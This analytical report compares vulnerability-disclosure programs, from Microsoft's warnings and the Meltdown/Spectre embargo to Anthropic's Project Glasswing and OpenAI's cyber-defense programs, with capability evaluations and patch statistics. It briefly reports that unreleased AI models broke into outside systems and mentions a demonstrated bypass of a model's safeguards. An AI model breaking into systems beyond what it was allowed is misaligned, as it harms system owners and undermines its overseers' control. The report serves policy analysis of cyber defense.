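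From late 2008 to the summer of 2025, Microsoft sent out about 200 monthly rounds of warnings. If some 80 companies received each round, as in 2021, members had about 16,000 opportunities to leak. One confirmed leak and two suspected ones make the rate roughly one in 5,000, well below the one in 1,000 that CERT/CC used as an illustration. The estimate is rough because membership varied and nobody can count the leaks that went unnoticed. Even at that rate, a program of this size would have a leak every five or six years, and in a weakest-link problem a single leak is enough to defeat the secrecy.

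### Meltdown and Spectre: a circle that was too small

Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can read those traces by timing how quickly memory responds. Meltdown used this method to let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre made other programs leak their own data, and it affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud providers had particular reason to worry because they run different customers' programs on the same machine.

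Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, reported Spectre to the three chip companies on June 1, 2017, and Meltdown some weeks later. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, rediscovered the flaws within months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Google reports Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| November 9 | Intel tells Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu |
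| November 20 | The parties settle on January 9 as the date of publication |
| Late December | The FreeBSD operating system project learns of the flaws |
| January 2, 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, reports a serious flaw in Intel processors |
| January 3 | Google and the other researchers publish, six days early |

Google extended its usual 90-day deadline twice, according to AMD's reply to Congress. The embargo lasted seven months and broke without any member handing over the secret. Linux developers write their code in public, and in the autumn they began a large, hurried change to how the system separates its own memory from that of other programs. The change made computers slower, which developers normally try hard to avoid, so outsiders wondered what it was for. On December 26 an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the change,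 citing the early execution of instructions as the reason. By January 3 an outside researcher had reproduced the Meltdown attack.

Telling fewer parties would not have prevented this, because the repair itself revealed the secret. Even the parties who knew could not always work together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said at a conference in August 2018 that Intel had dealt separately with the Linux companies Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical and had not let them talk to one another until the last week of December. The three companies spent months preparing separate fixes for much the same code.

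### What late notice cost

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, all knew about the flaws months in advance. On January 3 Amazon announced that it had already protected nearly all of the virtual machines it rents to customers, while its smaller competitors were just starting. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had severely limited its ability to work out how badly it was affected. After the disclosure, rivals that the larger companies had left out formed a small consortium of their own. Ars Technica reported that month that Scaleway, Packet, OVH and other providers had set up a shared chat channel to exchange test results and news about patches.

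Operating system projects had a harder job, since they had to change some of their most delicate code. FreeBSD said late notice had delayed its fixes. It released patches for its main version on March 14, ten weeks after publication. OpenBSD had no warning and added a Meltdown fix to its development version on February 21. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, called the process "selective disclosure" in favor of the largest companies.

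Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was also outside the embargo, but it released a Meltdown fix on January 4, five days before Canonical, which had known about the flaw since November. Debian could build on work that Linux developers had already published, while the BSD projects had to write their own fixes. Being left out therefore did the most harm to projects that could not reuse the insiders' fix.

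Nobody has shown that attackers exploited the delay. The parties that were informed late described their losses as weeks of exposure and emergency work. Early notice also did not guarantee good patches. On January 22, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its Spectre updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. Wider testing might have caught the problem, though Intel already had more knowledge and time than anyone else.

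### The questions from Congress

The US government learned about the flaws at the same time as the public. On January 24, 2018, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. They accepted that secrecy had a purpose, but asked who had chosen the companies in the embargo and whether anyone had considered the effect on companies outside it.

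Reuters reported the replies in February. Intel had not told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until January 3, after the press reports. Intel said it had seen no sign that hackers were using the flaws. It had not analyzed the risk to critical infrastructure because it did not think the flaws affected industrial control systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied that it had left the chip companies to decide whether to tell governments, as it normally did. Microsoft said it had warned several antivirus makers some weeks ahead so that their products would not clash with its patch.

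The replies show a gap that nobody was responsible for filling. The finder left it to the chip makers, and Intel saw no need to fill it. CERT/CC also had no time to prepare. Its first advisory told users to replace their processors, but it soon changed that advice to install updates instead.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January that Intel had meanwhile told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws. A former employee of the US National Security Agency told the newspaper that the Chinese government almost certainly knew about them as a result. Alibaba called the suggestion baseless, and no evidence of a leak has become public. Several senators raised the issue again at a Senate hearing that July. Joyce Kim of Arm testified that Arm had notified affected customers, some of them in China, within ten days of learning about the flaws.

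Intel and Arm had chosen whom to tell largely by who bought or built on their chips. This is a sensible way to find the companies that can install a repair, but it does not reliably identify everyone who needs one, and it does not show who can keep a secret.

### Between full membership and expulsion

Microsoft's tiers are a form of graded access, in which members that pose a higher risk get less detail and get it later. Suppose a member needs *T* hours to prepare and receives *t* hours' notice. If *t* is shorter than *T*, its customers go unprotected for *T* − *t* hours after the patch comes out. If the member leaks the details, attackers gain up to *t* hours before the patch. Cutting the notice from five days to six hours reduces the attackers' possible head start by 95%, but if a signature takes ten hours to write, customers go unprotected for four hours.

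The same cut would leave a project like FreeBSD, which needed weeks for its repair, with notice hardly better than none. Attackers can also do more with six hours than they used to, because an AI model can now turn a patch into a working attack in under an hour, as Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox. A general description gives attackers less to start from than a patch does, so withholding the proof of concept probably matters at least as much as shortening the notice.

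OpenBSD had faced this remedy a few months before Meltdown. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef told the project about KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, and reluctantly let it publish a quiet fix well before the embargo ended. Vanhoef later regretted this, because others could have worked out the flaw from the fix, and said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the publication date. Later notice kept the project in the disclosure process but limited the harm it could do. It is unknown whether the episode influenced Intel.

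Microsoft could also mark each member's copy of a proof of concept by varying small details that do not affect how it works, such as the order of two instructions. Seven such two-way choices give 2⁷ = 128 versions, enough for each of the 81 members in 2021 to get a different one. If a version turned up on a website, Microsoft would know which member had received it. Microsoft has used watermarks before, according to Bloomberg, but it is unclear whether it did so in February 2021.

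Marks work best against careless leakers. In 2012 the case number survived because whoever posted the code had not bothered to remove it. Two members can find the marks by comparing their copies, and someone who explains the flaw in their own words leaves no mark. Marks also identify the leaker only after the damage is done. They are probably most useful as a deterrent, and they let a consortium expel one company without restricting a whole country.

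A limited warning would have helped the groups that Intel left out. A small cloud provider could have prepared without knowing how Meltdown worked if it had heard that every machine would need an urgent restart around January 9, though even that would have fed speculation. The people writing the repairs needed the details and had to be able to discuss them. In 2019 the Linux developers adopted a procedure for sharing such details. A chip company reports a flaw to a small security team, which brings named individuals, including developers who work for competing companies, onto an encrypted mailing list. They agree to keep the secret but do not sign non-disclosure agreements, and they can ask to bring in other experts when the repair requires it.

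## Project Glasswing, which launched without OpenAI

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much other people depend on their software, whereas Intel and Arm had chosen whom to warn about Meltdown and Spectre largely by who used their chips. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named eleven partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

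### What the partners received

Partners could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic also expected them to test compiled programs without the source code and to do penetration testing, which simulates an attack. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model. A thousand runs over OpenBSD had cost just under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

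Partners could use Mythos only for security work, which ruled out research and development, while Anthropic had no such limit. According to DigitalToday, Logan Graham of Anthropic acknowledged this imbalance but called it standard practice at companies with their own research capabilities. The restriction hardly matters to a bank, which was not going to build AI models. But a rival developer that accepted these terms, as Google did, could use Mythos only to fix bugs while Anthropic could use it to build its next model.

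Anthropic decided who could join. Graham said many requests had come in since the announcement, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent the next two months lobbying for access.

### Whether Anthropic invited OpenAI

No published account shows whether Anthropic asked OpenAI to join before the launch. Two days after the launch, Graham said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind should take part in whatever Glasswing became, and that it could quickly turn into a consortium of all model developers led by a third party. In the launch announcement, Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, but this invitation did not include access to the model. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might be the best home for the work "in the medium term", but it was still running the program six months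 later.

Graham's remark about Google DeepMind is a small clue, because Google was already a partner. Google had probably joined as the maker of Chrome and Android, not as an AI developer. If Anthropic was choosing companies for their widely used software, it could have passed over OpenAI without meaning to exclude a competitor.

OpenAI also had a reason to stay out. It had been vetting security professionals for its own access program since February, and on April 14 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive work, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. Joining a rival's program a week before that release would have been awkward. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

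### The case for a head start

Anthropic argues for restricting the model on the grounds that other companies will soon have models that are as good at hacking, and some may release them without adequate safeguards. Attackers would then find flaws cheaply. Anthropic says that if the defenders of the most important software get the model first, they can repair the worst flaws before that happens.

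The value of this depends on how long the head start lasts and how much the defenders fix in that time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But on June 22, eleven weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI updated its cybersecurity model to a level that rivals Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

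OpenAI restricted its model too, so defenders kept some of their lead over attackers even after Anthropic lost its lead over OpenAI. But the argument is weaker as a reason for leaving OpenAI out, because keeping Mythos from a company that was about to have an equivalent could not have slowed the spread of hacking skills much.

A commercial reason remains, because a rival could use a restricted model's outputs to train its own, a practice called distillation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's official reason for limiting what its models will do is to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from using them to improve their own technology. Some customers suspect that Anthropic wants to keep the best technology for its own products. The investor Martin Casado wrote in April that it was "only a matter of time" before only the creators of the most powerful models had access to them. Casado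 has an interest in the matter, because he has invested in Cursor, a coding startup that competes with Anthropic. But Google's membership suggests that Anthropic was willing to rely on contract terms with at least one direct competitor.

### How access widened, and who was still left out

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations have Mythos Preview |
| Mid-May | Anthropic tells partners they may share findings with outsiders |
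| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Anthropic offers members a newer model, Mythos 5, and releases Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public |
| June 12 | A US government order leads Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 for about 100 US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
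| October 6 | Anthropic announces that members will move to a program with three levels of access |

For the first five weeks, confidentiality terms limited what partners could tell anyone else. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that the partners had asked for these terms because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared being targeted by attackers. In May, Anthropic told partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, subject to responsible disclosure norms.

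The change reduced the disadvantage of being outside, because a partner that found a flaw affecting OpenAI could now warn it. But partners decided for themselves whether to share, so outsiders still had no guarantee of being warned.

While the program still had about 50 members, Trump administration officials opposed a plan to add roughly 70 more, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. They cited security concerns, and one source said the extra members might use so much computing power that it would hamper the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic was also investigating a possible case of unauthorized access to the model.

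The June expansion was about twice as large as the one the officials had opposed, and Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government on the new one. The new organizations came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organizations whose code, if successfully attacked, could cause catastrophic harm, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. An attack on OpenAI could probably also affect that many people, given how many use ChatGPT, but Anthropic did not name the new members in its announcement.

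Other countries had complained about the first round. IDM described all the initial partners as American and pointed out that none came from Australia or New Zealand. BT, the first British company to join publicly, did so only in June (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). The European Union negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

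The EU lost access because of the June 12 export control directive, which barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by turning off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available, so members could presumably continue searching with Mythos Preview.

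Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the method that turned up a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives were among those who had raised the concerns. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so a member may have helped cause a suspension that affected the other members. More than 100 security researchers objected that the suspension was hampering defensive work.

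When the government let Mythos 5 return on June 26, all of the approved organizations were American. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. The full reversal came four days later, but the government kept a role in admissions. In July, CNBC's sources said that the government now had to approve the partner lists of both Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called participation voluntary. If the sources are right, Anthropic could no longer admit a competitor without government approval.

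In October, invitations gave way to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three levels:

- Defense Access is for ordinary security work such as checking vulnerabilities and analyzing malware. Individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff carry out authorized attacks to test defenses. They need evidence of their work and can have up to 75 users.
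- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. None of the listed requirements depends on whether the applicant competes with Anthropic, so in principle OpenAI could apply to search its own code. Outside developers can at least see the requirements now, which they could not in April.

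### What the partners found

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

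Outsiders can't check most of this, because the flaws are in private code or still under embargo. Anthropic also did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, though there are signs that they were fixing a lot. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an engineer to it the same day, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software.

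### What happened to the open-source findings

The count from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is separate and much better documented. The figures below cover flaws of every severity, while the earlier May table covers only serious ones. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from a copy of its dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The newer figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

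| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. The rate makes the model look somewhat better than it is. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

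In April, the security company VulnCheck found 40 entries in the CVE catalog that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. In June, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at the current pace. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and worried that attackers would too.

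The ledger is Anthropic's list of findings it has reported or plans to report. For each one, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. This stops Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding later, though it doesn't prove that the thousands of unpublished findings are real.

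Garrity looked at the ledger again after an update in late August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, raised several problems:

- Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed.
- Where both had rated a flaw, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.
- Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the number marked as fixed, which made Garrity doubt that over 90% of the findings were real.
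- Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue, or when someone edits the details and the finding gets a new hash. The severity gap is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with the outside reviewers' finding in May that only 62% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical deserved that rating. The difference between 421 and 202 may be partly due to the delay before Anthropic publishes a fixed flaw, but Garrity could not reconcile the figures.

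In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence in the post.

Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the usual 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was much less convincing by November, when every report from May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 reports from May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch. The true share may be somewhat lower because some fixes were unannounced and some reports were duplicates.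 But overload now looks like the main explanation, and Schneier was right that finding flaws had not led to many repairs in open-source software.

### How far patching limited the program

Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic reported about 149 new ones a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new ones.

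In the earlier model's terms, *K* was about 530 for these five months, and Anthropic alone had already found far more flaws than that. If all projects shared the same maintainers, a second developer's findings would have added almost nothing to the number of flaws fixed. But each project has its own maintainers, and those of a small, neglected project may have time for a report that the Linux developers would not. A second developer could still have helped by searching projects that Anthropic had not reached.

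A second bottleneck occurred before reports reached the maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through them. Anthropic says it has not reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Some of the unreported findings are duplicates, but many are probably real flaws that nobody has told the maintainers about.

Anthropic had partly anticipated this. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and that many partners were already using Mythos to write patches. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits help developers write patches, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust each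 patch.

### What OpenAI could have changed

Nobody has compared what OpenAI's models and Mythos find in the same code, so any harm from OpenAI's absence can only be inferred.

Having OpenAI search for more open-source flaws would probably have done little to increase the number fixed, but its findings could have helped reviewers choose which of Anthropic's candidates to check first. Anthropic had nearly 38,000 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them. Reviewers could have started with any flaws that OpenAI's models had also found independently, on the theory that attackers would find them too. Maintainers had already fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic's reports arrived, so other people were finding some of what Mythos found. Comparing the two companies' lists would also have given a rough estimate of how many flaws both had missed.

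This benefit did not require OpenAI to use Mythos, because the two companies could have compared hashes of their findings. They would first have needed a common way to describe a flaw, since different descriptions of the same bug produce different hashes.

Separate searching also makes more work for maintainers, who have to sort out duplicate reports. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own other findings. Two companies reporting separately would presumably produce more duplicates, but there is no count of how many reports from OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped.

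OpenAI's engineers could have made more difference than its models. If it had lent twenty people to open-source projects from late May, and each had finished one patch every two weeks, they would have added about 230 patches by November, raising the total from 629 to about 860. The team's size and pace are invented, and maintainers would have had to review the patches, but the example shows that even a modest team could have added many patches. Joining Glasswing would not have automatically produced that team, and OpenAI could have sent engineers to open-source projects without being a partner. The program gave its partners a model and asked them to secure important software. Akrites, which both companies joined, was a more direct way to pool engineers' work.

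Only OpenAI could search its private code for flaws, and it had to use its own models. Anthropic itself said that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Any harm to the security of OpenAI's own systems therefore probably came from difficult flaws that Mythos would have found but OpenAI's models missed, mainly during the eleven weeks before OpenAI had a comparable model. It is unknown whether there were any such flaws.

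A serious flaw at OpenAI could have hurt people beyond its customers. If attackers had stolen one of its most capable models, they could have run it without safeguards, and the defenders' head start would have ended early. This is the strongest security reason why Anthropic should have helped its competitor, and it applies to any developer close to the frontier.

OpenAI might have refused such help. To search its code with Mythos, it would have had to run a rival's model over some of its most valuable secrets. Anthropic's current access program normally requires participants to let it retain data to watch for misuse, which would be hard for a direct competitor to accept. A neutral host could run the search and show the results only to the code's owner. The two companies also nearly agreed to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test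 Each Other’s AI*. Such tests can reveal weaknesses in a rival's models without either company handing over its source code.

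## OpenAI's separate cyber defense programs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The program gave defenders easier access to OpenAI's models by relaxing safeguards for people who had verified their identity. Those safeguards had hindered legitimate security work. A request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from an attacker, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), so a model that refuses attackers will also refuse some owners.

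| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Was it a response to Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Launched Trusted Access for Cyber | No |
| April 14 | Released GPT-5.4-Cyber and added levels of access | Partly |
| May 11 | Launched Daybreak, which combines its models, a code-scanning tool and a network of security companies | Probably |
| June 22 | Released a stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber and started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits | Unclear |
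| August 27 | Published an open letter on cyber defense, backed by more than 100 companies | Probably not, and Anthropic signed it |

OpenAI had probably begun work on GPT-5.4-Cyber before Glasswing, since a week is hardly enough time to train and test a model. But the wording of the announcement looks more like a reply to Glasswing. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Constellation Research, an analyst firm, took this as a jab at Anthropic, according to IDM.

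Gizmodo's *‘Daybreak’* called the May program OpenAI's answer to Glasswing, and the timing is consistent with that. But the program's main scanning tool, Codex Security, had been in private testing since about October 2025. Patch the Planet addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws, which OpenAI would have faced even without a rival.

### How defenders get in

An individual joins Trusted Access for Cyber by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). Members can then apply for higher levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences in access with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack. With Trusted Access, it wrote one but refused to try it on a live website.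 GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for authorized work such as penetration testing, wrote the attack and tried it on a live website.

The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber refused less than GPT-5.5 but was not meant to be much more capable. The June version was more capable, turning 39.5% of the known flaws in one benchmark into working attacks, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5. Before June, defenders without the highest level of access therefore missed out on little besides permission for some tasks. Since then, they have also lacked access to the more capable model.

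The other programs have their own ways in:

- Any company can fill in a short form to request a Daybreak scan of its code. For direct use of the models, OpenAI has since August offered Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for more sensitive work such as simulated attacks.
- Security companies apply to become Daybreak partners, and OpenAI decides whether their plans are a good fit. Partners use the models on their customers' behalf. The customers get the results but no access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).
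- Maintainers of open-source projects apply to Patch the Planet. If selected, they get a Trail of Bits engineer for a week.
- Any organization can ask to sign the open letter, subject to OpenAI's approval.

Taking applications has a clear advantage over Anthropic's original invitations, because a security team in Australia or New Zealand, where Glasswing had no partners at first, could apply to OpenAI at once. The difference was smaller for access to OpenAI's most permissive models, which it reserved for an invitation-only group in February. In April it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", but somebody there still has to judge whether a penetration tester is trustworthy. Anthropic switched to applications in October.

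A rival developer would probably find the two companies' terms about equally unattractive. OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive models for customers who do not let it see how they use them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would want to expose its security work to the other.

### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same tasks. One task, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

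| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, April | Mythos Preview: 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | No completed run |
| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, June | Mythos 5: 83.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% |

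The April figures for the expert tasks and GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The other April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Axios reported the CyberGym scores.

Ten runs are too few to show which of two such closely matched models is better. Even the May result on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If two equally good models complete nine of 20 runs between them, they will split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI's longest single tasks did not show a clear difference either. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI let it work longer. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a lead, because no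 other model had completed it.

AISI's GPT-5.5 results, published on April 30, showed that OpenAI had nearly caught up with Anthropic on some tests in a little over three weeks. Anthropic pulled ahead again with a newer version of Mythos Preview, but by June 22 OpenAI was narrowly ahead on CyberGym. Anthropic's lead lasted between three and eleven weeks, depending on the test, far less than Anthropic's lowest estimate of six months.

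None of these tests quite measures what Glasswing's partners were doing, because the simulated networks had no defenders and CyberGym uses known flaws. Schneier (2026) based the title claim of *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* on AISI's evaluation and pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5. But the public version has strict safeguards, so attackers could not count on the same help.

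The latest test used Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models, so the test shows how much OpenAI's models have improved since the spring but not whether they are better than Anthropic's.

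### Companies in both programs

At least six companies have taken part in both Glasswing and OpenAI's programs: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after Glasswing began, lists all six as participants. There may be more, because Anthropic did not name most of Glasswing's members.

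These companies can use some of their work from one program in the other. OpenAI asks participants to share what they discover, and since mid-May Anthropic has let its partners share findings, tools and code. If Cisco finds a flaw in an open-source component with Mythos, it can report it to the maintainers and use an OpenAI model to look for similar ones. It can also run both models on its own code and count the flaws that both find. That count would be the best available evidence of how much a second developer adds, but no company appears to have published one.

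A partner cannot lend Mythos to OpenAI or use it to develop its own AI products. Partners presumably also have no access to the thousands of open-source findings that Anthropic has not yet reported. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can compare their full lists of findings, so shared partners are a poor substitute for an agreement between the two developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic did sign the same letter in August. Welch (2026), in *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*, lists Amazon and Microsoft among the other signatories, and Google also signed. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* linked the letter to incidents in which unreleased models from both companies had broken into outside systems.

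In OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories want frontier developers to provide access to models, money and training, and to share tools and threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers. Rival developers are not on that list of recipients. The letter sets no amounts or deadlines, and it did not create a consortium. A week later, OpenAI on its own promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support.

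### Whether two programs meant duplicate reports

Some evidence supports the view that parallel programs are wasteful. Both companies' models searched OpenBSD and Firefox for flaws. OpenAI also searched the Linux kernel and found hundreds of possible flaws during the same months that Linux maintainers were complaining about duplicate reports.

There is still no count of how many flaws OpenAI and Anthropic both reported, but a rough calculation gives a maximum overlap for Patch the Planet. By early November, the program had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Anthropic's own open-source scan had by then led to about 7.5 reports per project. If Anthropic had also searched all 72 codebases and reported an average number of flaws in each, it would have sent about 540 reports. Even if all of them were duplicates, about three quarters of the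 issues from Patch the Planet would still have been new. The maximum overlap could be higher, since well-known projects probably received more reports than average.

Maintainers complain more about other people's AI reports than about those from OpenAI and Anthropic. One told Trail of Bits that "countless people" had been running AI audits on the project and reporting every nitpick. Another said that AI-generated reports were typically right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model". Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the selection probably favors its own work, but it had no obvious reason to prefer complaints about strangers to complaints about Anthropic. Merging the two companies' programs would not have stopped strangers from sending reports, and OpenAI may have increased the number of strangers doing so by giving so many people access.

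Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls duplicate reports the easiest of the maintainers' problems to solve technically. A simple AI tool can compare each new report with the open ones, especially if both name the affected lines of code. False reports and exaggerated severity are harder because the tool has to know what the project considers a security problem. But an AI developer can remove only the duplicates it can see. If Anthropic and OpenAI each clean up their own lists and report privately, a maintainer may still get the same flaw from both, which Akrites is meant to prevent.

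### What the rivalry added

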